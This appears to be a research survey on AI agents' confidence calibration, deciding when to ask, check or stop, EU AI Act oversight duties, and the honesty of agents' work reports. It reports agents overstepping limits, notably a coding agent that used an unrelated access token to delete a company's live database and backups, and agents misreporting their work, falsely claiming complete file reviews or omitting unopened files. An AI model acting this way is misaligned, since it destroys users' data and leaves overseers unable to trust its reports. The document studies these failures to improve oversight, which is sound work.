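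A second experiment tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine small coding contracts, one at a time, that earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of success, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models mostly accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined the rest, as a rational contractor would, but their forecasts were too high and they accepted too many.

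Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned about nothing. Sonnet got no better at ranking the contracts, but it earned more by applying a stricter standard. A reviewer can do the same for an agent by raising the threshold for acceptance.

Nobody seems to have repeated the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues on the models of late 2026, but newer tests on other tasks have had more mixed results. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on hard questions that required web research. The agents' confidence in their final answers had an average AUROC of 0.85, much higher than that of any forecast in the coding experiment. An agent may find it easier to notice that it hasn't found an answer than to notice a fault in its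 finished patch.

At the halfway point, no signal that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Research agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence may refer to an approach unrelated to the final answer. Halfway confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models.

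In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents predict their own scores on scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. On tasks where a specialist program beat the agent's model working alone, the researchers expressed the prediction error as a share of the gap between those two scores. Three mid-sized and large open models overestimated their scores by an average of 7% to 9% of the gap, and Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated its scores by an average of about 2%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so Sonnet 5's individual predictions may have been less accurate than its average suggests.

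Telling the agents to verify their work made little difference, and about three-quarters of the runs checked only the format of the answer. A tool that scored the work against the correct answers cut the average error from 9% to less than 1% for one model and from 7% to 3% for another. Real users don't have the correct answers, but they can often supply a weaker check, such as tests or examples with known results.

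### Predicting success from activations

A company that runs an open model itself can also train a probe to forecast success. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the model's final-layer activations at the end of each action, such as a database query. They averaged these activations over the run, leaving out the final "submit" command, and compressed the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression turned those numbers into a probability of success.

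The probe's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 across three small coding models and three kinds of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for rescaled token probabilities. The probe also beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which summarises a run's token probabilities in 48 numbers, in eight of the nine comparisons.

The models had only 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and the runs lasted at most ten turns, so the results may not carry over to long tasks. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task and averaged over complete runs. They argue that a probe could raise an alarm before an action takes effect, but they didn't measure how well probes predict success from an unfinished run.

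### Routing work by confidence

The obvious use for any of these scores is to accept work above a threshold and send the rest to people. For a threshold t, two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of the work that the system accepts without review, and risk is the share of that accepted work that fails:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\Pr(c\geq t)\qquad\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\Pr(Y=0\mid c\geq t)$$

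Here c is the confidence in a piece of work, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to decide, and to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener that formalised the trade-off.

Li and colleagues report figures for research agents that give three points on such a curve. About 62% of the runs failed. Flagging every final answer with less than 90% confidence caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. In 100 runs, about 54 answers would be flagged, 47 of them wrong, and about 15 of the 46 unflagged answers would also be wrong.

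| Accept final answers with confidence of | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | 100% | 62% |
| 80% or more | 70% | 48% |
| 90% or more | 46% | 32% |

The values are approximate because they combine averages over several models and tests. Routing roughly halves the risk here, but a third of the answers to which the agents assigned at least 90% confidence were still wrong.

The coding agents' forecasts are much less useful for routing. About 72 of every 100 patches failed across the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. In ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches received a score of 70% or more, so a 70% threshold would accept about 52 of the 72. In bug-finding review, 45% of them scored that high, so the same threshold would accept about 32.

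Kaddour and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 working patches would pass the threshold. Even if all of them passed, 65% of the accepted patches would fail under ordinary review (52 out of 80) and 53% under bug-finding review (32 out of 60). If ordinary review passed working patches at the same 72% rate as failed ones, the accepted patches would fail as often as patches picked at random.

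The relationship between confidence and accuracy also differs greatly between models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all test items and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same whatever share of its most confident answers was kept. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all items, but on only 55.1% of its most confident 30% and 11.3% of its most confident 10%, so a company that accepted only that 10% would have accepted mostly errors.

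The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose a review costs r, an undetected failure costs L, and reviewers catch every failure. Accepting a piece of work that has a probability p of success then costs (1 − p)L on average, which is less than the cost of a review when

$$p>1-\frac{r}{L}$$

If a review costs €10 and a wrong ticket costs €200, the travel company should accept bookings without review when they have more than a 95% chance of being right. This rule works only if the percentages are accurate. In the coding study, Gemini's forecasts near 100% came true only about 20% of the time. If a booking agent had that record, the company would lose about €160 on average for each booking it accepted to save the €10 cost of a review.

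Many companies have a fixed amount of reviewing time instead of a fixed price per review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) treats this as a separate problem of choosing which answers to inspect so that wrong information doesn't remain among the unreviewed ones. If all failures are equally serious, reviewers can start with the work the agent is least confident about. But a booking that costs ten times as much as another may deserve a check even when the agent is more confident about it.

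### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration uses past results to replace an agent's forecasts with more accurate ones. A common version, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b so that a raw forecast c becomes c′:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'}=a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

This can correct forecasts that are too high, too low or too extreme, which makes a cost-based threshold usable. But if a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Accepting the same share of work carries the same risk as before, and only the percentage used as the cutoff changes.

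For GPT-5.2-Codex, the rescaled forecasts would be well calibrated but probably close to 35% for almost every patch, since the raw forecasts barely separated good patches from bad. A 70% threshold would then accept few patches or none. That would be safer than accepting dozens of faulty patches, but people would have to review nearly everything.

If an agent tends to be more confident when it fails, as DeepSeek-R1 was, a negative value of a would reverse the order and make the score useful. A company would need strong evidence that the pattern holds on new work before relying on it. Any fitted curve can also go out of date. If an upgrade raises an agent's success rate from 35% to 60%, the old curve will make its forecasts too low. If the tasks get harder, the forecasts will be too high.

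Training can change the order of an agent's forecasts as well as their percentages. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks and rewarded it when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version, and it completed about as many tasks as before.

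Much of that improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of all steps that belonged to successful runs. Always reporting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Training also improved how well the agent's confidence ranked its steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while 20% of all runs succeeded. The trained agent recognised sooner which tasks it would fail, but it became no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of several attempts to keep.

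### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon legally entitle some reviewers to better information. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and three of its articles are directly relevant to how these systems present uncertainty.

Article 13 requires that the organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances that could affect its performance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions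 must state that level and how the provider measured it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to another law firm, Garrigues, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in its notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly changes deadlines.

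High-risk AI systems include those used in education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The rules for such systems would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that books flights or repairs software.

The Act doesn't require a confidence figure, so how displaying one could help meet these duties is a matter of interpretation. Showing "77%" alone probably wouldn't help much. Gemini's reviewers gave patches an average confidence of 77%, but only 22% of the patches worked, so a person who took the figure literally would rely on the system far too much.

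For the agent that ranks applicants, a useful display would first state what the confidence number predicts, such as the chance that a trained recruiter would agree with the ranking. Otherwise, recruiters may interpret "confidence" differently, as the chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues did. Next to the number, the display should give the track record at that confidence level, for instance "of 200 past rankings at this level, recruiters agreed with 130", with the date, system version and kind of job. Recruiters could use this record to interpret the output, and employers could compare it with the accuracy the provider declared.

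A confidence percentage alone isn't enough to make recruiters aware of automation bias. The display could also list what the agent did not check and link each claim about an applicant to the relevant line of the CV, so that the recruiter can check the ranking. The provider should also publish the risk of error at the threshold where the system stops flagging rankings for review, and measure how often recruiters accept wrong rankings. If past results show that the confidence figure doesn't separate good rankings from bad ones, the provider should leave it out, because it would give recruiters a reason to trust the system without helping them find its errors.

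## When an agent should ask, check or stop

An agent that is unsure of its next action can carry on anyway, check something itself, ask its user a clarifying question, or stop and hand the task back. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be wrong and how serious an error would be.

In the simplest case, a question settles the matter completely. Let e be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Carrying on costs eL on average, so the agent should ask when

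$$eL>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad e>\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute. If an error would take ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 10%. If it would take 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work, the agent should ask when the chance is above 0.01%. An agent that is 99% sure should therefore go ahead in the first case and ask in the second.

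*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of agents that operate computers and robots, applies similar reasoning to reversibility. A slightly doubtful action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it, but the same doubt may be unacceptable if it can't.

The rule for when an agent should ask a question has the same form as Chow's rule for classifiers, except that the agent asks where the classifier would refuse to decide. The rule for sending finished work to a reviewer also has this form, but an agent can apply the rule for asking before any damage is done.

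### Comparing a question with the alternatives

Asking a question usually leaves some doubt, and an agent can reduce doubt in other ways too. If a response costs c and leaves a chance e′ of error, its expected total cost is c + e′L, and the agent should choose the response with the lowest total. The table uses invented figures for a booking agent that estimates a 20% chance that it has the wrong departure city.

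| Response | Cost | Chance of error afterwards | Expected total, refundable ticket (an error costs €5) | Expected total, non-refundable ticket (an error costs €200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | €0 | 20% | €1.00 | €40.00 |
| Check past bookings | €0.10 | 12% | €0.70 | €24.10 |
| Ask the traveller | €2 | 1% | €2.05 | €4.00 |
| Stop and hand the task back | €15 | 0% | €15.00 | €15.00 |

A quick check is best for the refundable ticket, and a question isn't worth the traveller's time. The agent should ask about the non-refundable one and stop if the traveller doesn't reply.

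The right response also depends on who knows the answer. Lin and colleagues describe systems that hand over a decision only when the other party's expected loss, plus a penalty for asking, is lower than the system's own expected loss. A traveller knows the departure city but probably not the airline's baggage fee, so the agent should ask about the city and look up the fee.

Decision theorists use "value of information" to mean the expected improvement from learning something before acting, which is different from the amount of information learned. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive could affect the choice, but asking which airline they prefer couldn't, even though the answer would reveal something about them.

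Lin and colleagues use a more general measure, which they credit to other researchers, called intervention advantage. For a response i and the record h of the task so far, it is

$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid \text{do}(i),h\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid \text{continue},h\right]$$

where U is the value of the outcome. The agent, or an overseer, should intervene when the advantage exceeds the cost. For the non-refundable ticket, asking reduces the expected loss from €40 to €2, an advantage of €38 for a €2 question. Once the agent has paid, the chance of a wrong ticket is still 20%, but the question no longer helps.

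Chow's rule is the special case in which the only alternative to answering is to refuse, at a fixed penalty. The advantage of refusing then rises with the risk of error, so a single risk threshold is enough to decide when to refuse. For agents, two runs with the same risk can need different treatment, because the error may be easy to prevent in one and already permanent in the other. An alarm is therefore useful only if it comes while the agent can still change the outcome.

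### Why irreversible actions need fixed rules

The threshold of 0.01% is easy to calculate but very hard to use. If an agent's true error rate is e, the chance that it completes n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a company needs

$$(1-0.0001)^n\leq 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

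error-free trials. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. A travel company that handles 50 bookings a day would need about 20 months to reach 30,000, and an upgrade to the model could make the earlier trials irrelevant.

The agent's own confidence is no substitute, because even leading models can be overconfident. Their stated confidence is not reliable enough to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk.

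Coarse, fixed rules can limit the worst outcomes even when an agent's confidence is inaccurate, which is a strong argument for using them. Software outside the model can require a person to confirm every payment, deletion or message to a customer, however confident the agent is. Lin and colleagues describe a stricter approach, capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk.

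Confirming only irreversible actions can take little time. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, and each confirmation takes a minute, confirming them all takes about eight minutes per 1,000 calls. Approving every call would take nearly 17 hours. But someone has to identify the irreversible actions beforehand, and an agent with broad permissions may find one that nobody thought of.

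### The PocketOS deletion

That happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live database in seconds. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume, which held the live data.

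The company had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so the same command deleted them too. The newest separate backup was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

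When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. If an error would waste 10,000 minutes of work, a one-minute question is worthwhile whenever the risk of error is above 0.01%, and a guess is far more likely than that to be wrong. The agent could also have checked which systems used the volume, or left the credentials problem for a person.

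However, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates an explanation by continuing the text in its context, which by then included the deletion, its consequences and a request to explain them. "I guessed" is a plausible continuation of that text whether or not the model had shown any sign of doubt before the deletion. Token probabilities from the time of the deletion, or repeated runs from that point, would be better evidence.

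If the agent was unsure and acted anyway, its developers need to connect its uncertainty to its decisions to prevent a repeat. But if it was confident and wrong, a rule telling it to ask when unsure would not have prevented the mistake. Narrower permissions, separate backups and a compulsory confirmation would have helped in both cases, as would a delay before deletion, which makes the loss from an error much smaller.

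### Early systems that asked for help

Researchers were building agents that ask for help before language-model agents became common. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that learns by trial and error and estimates whether it can recover from its current situation. When the estimate falls below 0.5, it requests a reset, so a person doesn't have to watch it all the time.

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible next steps with a probability for each, and the robot keeps the steps that pass a threshold set by conformal prediction. If one step remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the table.

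KnowNo replaces an arbitrary confidence threshold with a target success rate, but very high targets require a lot of data. With an allowed error rate of 0.01%, the method it uses, conformal prediction, needs at least 9,999 held-out examples before it can rule out any option.

A good estimate of uncertainty also has no effect if the robot doesn't act on it. Lin and colleagues report that robotic agents in a later test showed a "yes-man" pattern, going ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do.

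### Tests with missing instructions

Researchers test whether language-model agents ask when they should by removing details from tasks and giving the agents a way to request them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering tool use, office work and software repair. They ran agents on each version to see whether the missing detail mattered. They then tested five models with a simulated user that answered only questions about the missing details.

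The table shows the results for the tool-use tasks. A model succeeds if at least one of three attempts works.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions allowed | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
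| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores with full instructions are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that leading models could already do. Asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. GPT-5.2 asked most often, but each of its questions raised the success rate less than half as much as each question from the other models. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve.

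Agents could do worse with a vague detail than with a missing one. When a task mentioned "the file" without naming it, they often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas they noticed the gap more easily when the detail was left out entirely.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When told that the user was very busy, the model asked 124 questions, which raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no such note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to help and that it shouldn't guess, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 questions to 186 therefore added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. An agent can evidently become more selective when told that the user is busy, but it also leaves out some useful questions.

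*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Its 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps or contradictions, three to five per task, and most become apparent only as the agent works. The researchers designed them so that an agent couldn't guess or look up the answers, and it had to resolve every one in a task to pass.

Their main measure, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps that an agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps (80%) but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant (8%), gets an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. This prevents an agent from scoring well by asking about everything.

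With full information, the four models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they passed 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it resolved 61% of the gaps and 54% of its questions were relevant. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independent of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time.

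These scores probably make agents look worse than they would in ordinary work, because the researchers excluded tasks that models could pass without asking. Training can improve how well models ask questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it asked better questions and passed more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

### Rules the user forgot to mention

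The missing detail may be a limit on what the agent is allowed to do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks for *AM-Bench*. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools), with 20,160 runs in total.

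Agents finished 77.0% of tasks with complete instructions but only 13.8% of those with a missing goal. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5%, but none of those runs also followed all the unstated rules. Nobody had told the agents these rules, so they weren't being disobedient. A missing goal usually stops an agent from finishing, but a missing rule doesn't. A booking agent can't buy a ticket without knowing the destination, but it can easily buy one for €500 without knowing that the company's limit is €300.

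Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the complete version of that task. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would restore all the missing information. Users should therefore state constraints at the start, and developers shouldn't rely on agents to ask about them.

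The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A company that tests only the model could therefore misjudge how its finished agent will behave.

An agent's finished work may not show that it should have asked the user for more detail. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write reports. The reports met the users' needs less well, but their citations still supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked only the sources could approve a report that answered the wrong question. The agents often failed to notice that details were missing, and sometimes noticed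 but carried on without asking.

### When to ask during a task

Asking at the start doesn't always work, because an agent may not yet know what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of the database tasks, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the data. But an agent that waits to ask may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime.

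Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this effect in more than 6,000 runs on 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW. They turned off the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing detail at set points in the work. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means information such as which file or data source to use.

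| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Goal, software repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Input, software repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it after 70% of the work made no difference. On the software-repair tasks, agents succeeded more often with an answer than without one, even when it came after 90% of the work. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any answer supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. On the office tasks, learning the goal had no clear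 effect, partly because agents failed most of these tasks even with full instructions.

The researchers also measured how often, and when, three models asked questions without being told to, in 300 runs on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results also apply to these tasks, the questions came too late to help when the missing information was the goal.

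A sensible policy would be for the agent to confirm the goal after a brief look at the task, and to ask about inputs as soon as it fails to find them. It can wait longer to ask for permission, but must do so before the irreversible action. The booking agent would therefore confirm the destination before searching for fares and get approval for the price before paying.

Low confidence partway through a task isn't always a good reason to interrupt it. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's stated confidence on research tasks. In one, the agent paused to rethink whenever its confidence at a step fell below 80%. In the other, it finished the task and, if its confidence in the final answer was low, started again, treating the previous answer as probably wrong. Checking at the end did better for both models on all three sets of tasks. Research agents can wait until the end because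 a poor search does no lasting harm, but an agent that spends money or deletes files can't start again in the same way.

### Learning which questions help

CLEAT trains an agent to estimate the value of a question directly. From the same point in a task, the system runs the agent several times after asking a particular question and several times without asking it. The difference in average results is the value of asking. A small controller learns to predict this value, and the agent asks only when the prediction is positive. The comparison accounts for how well the agent would do without that question, including any questions it would ask later.

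Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, comparing CLEAT with 13 other methods in ten settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten, though some leads were small. On a travel-planning test, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. On airline customer service, it led by only 35.0% to 33.3%. When the researchers used information gain to choose which questions to practise, two of six scores were lower than without this guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work itself.

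The method has worked only with simulated users so far. It also needs to restart the same conversation many times, which a company can't do with a real traveller. The agent can choose only from a prepared list of things to ask about.

### Asking in everyday use

Data from real use is scarcer. Anthropic examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

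Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, which has the agent plan before it acts, may affect the figures. Complex tasks may also simply offer more occasions to ask. The data covers one company's product and doesn't show whether the questions led to better results.

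The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), according to Claude's own classification. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action.

### The cost of asking too often

Every question interrupts someone and holds up the work until they reply. If a booking agent asked a one-minute question at each of 20 steps, the traveller would spend 20 minutes answering and might as well book the flight without it.

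People may also stop reading frequent requests. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But confirmations can't protect people who have turned them off, which is a good reason to reserve them for actions that could do lasting harm.

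Even useful questions can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated plainly in the instructions. The answers followed the preferences people had given, so the questions worked as intended.

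People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's answers, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 61%. The questions therefore made people accept more answers, both faulty and correct, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

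The effect was strongest for errors related to the assistant's questions. People accepted 60% of answers containing an error when the error concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another part. People who had told the assistant what they wanted on a topic may have assumed it had got the rest of that topic right. The choices had no real consequences for them, so people may be more careful when spending their own money.

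This adds a hidden cost to the ask-or-act rule when a person reviews the result. Suppose asking reduces the agent's error rate from e to e′ but raises the share of errors that the person accepts from 39% to 52%. Fewer errors get through only if

$$0.52\,e'<0.39\,e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e'<0.75\,e$$

With these figures, a question has to prevent more than a quarter of the agent's errors to offset the weaker review. Asking which departure city the traveller means could easily do that, but asking about seat preference probably wouldn't. The final confirmation should also repeat the requirements the agent didn't ask about. If the agent asked only about the date, the traveller should still see the departure city, the price and the refund conditions before approving the payment.

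## What agents report to people and to other agents

When an agent finishes a task, its user usually reads only the final report, because retracing the trajectory behind it can take as long as doing the work. A traveller who repeated all 60 of a booking agent's fare searches would gain nothing from having used the agent. The report is therefore often the overseer's main evidence of what the agent did.

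Other agents depend on these reports too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a long task in a new session relies on the records of earlier sessions. If a false claim gets past the first reader, it may never be checked again.

### Claims beyond the evidence and claims against it

A report can mislead its reader in several ways, as these examples from a booking show.

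| Sentence in the report | What the agent did | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The ticket is refundable" | Saw the label "flexible", which usually means refundable | The claim goes beyond the evidence |
| "I checked the fare conditions" | Never opened them | The agent's own record contradicts the claim |
| "I recommend the 9:40 flight" | Opened 12 of 60 fares | The report leaves out a gap in the work |

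Better calibration would fix the claim about refunds, because "probably refundable" describes the evidence accurately. But changing the other claim to "I probably checked the fare conditions" would be no improvement, because the text the agent works from includes a record of every page it opened, so it has no reason to be unsure.

An agent that says it checked the fare conditions when it did not is overclaiming. This is a failure of honesty more than of calibration, because the agent could have got the fact right from its own record. It may not be a lie, since a lie usually requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and a model may write "I checked the fare conditions" simply because reports on finished bookings tend to include that sentence.

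*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming without reference to intent. It suggests that models may overclaim because training rewarded reports that merely looked complete, or because training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported and never learned to report unfinished work. Under either explanation, a model could overclaim without misjudging a probability.

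The recommendation of the 9:40 flight contains no false statement about the search. Measures of calibration and faithful expression would miss the problem, because they score only the claims an agent makes.

### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, measures overclaiming and omission in long reviews. Agents received collections of 100 to 519 files. One task was to plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog, another was to vet mathematical proofs, and three were to look for problems in code. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. In the prompts, they asked agents to state the scope of their review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

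Twelve models did each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the unopened files.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
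| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

An overseer who reads "I reviewed every file" needs to know how often that claim is true. 775 agents made the claim, but only 366 agents opened every file, so at least 409 of the claims (53%) were false.

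In one false report, Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its coverage.

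The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims in 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it did not mention the gap in another 66%. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked it as the most honest.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Unread text explains most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. The false claims didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their readers knew that work remained. Their higher miss rate was partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.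 Of the missed defects, 58% (993 of 1,702) were in reviews with a misleading report.

A file counts as opened if the agent sees a single line that appears in no other file, even in search results. This lenient criterion avoids unfairly accusing agents that search selectively of overclaiming, but it also misses some exaggeration. GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the run counted as complete because the model had seen something from each proof. Only 19.3% of all runs covered every line that the researchers could track.

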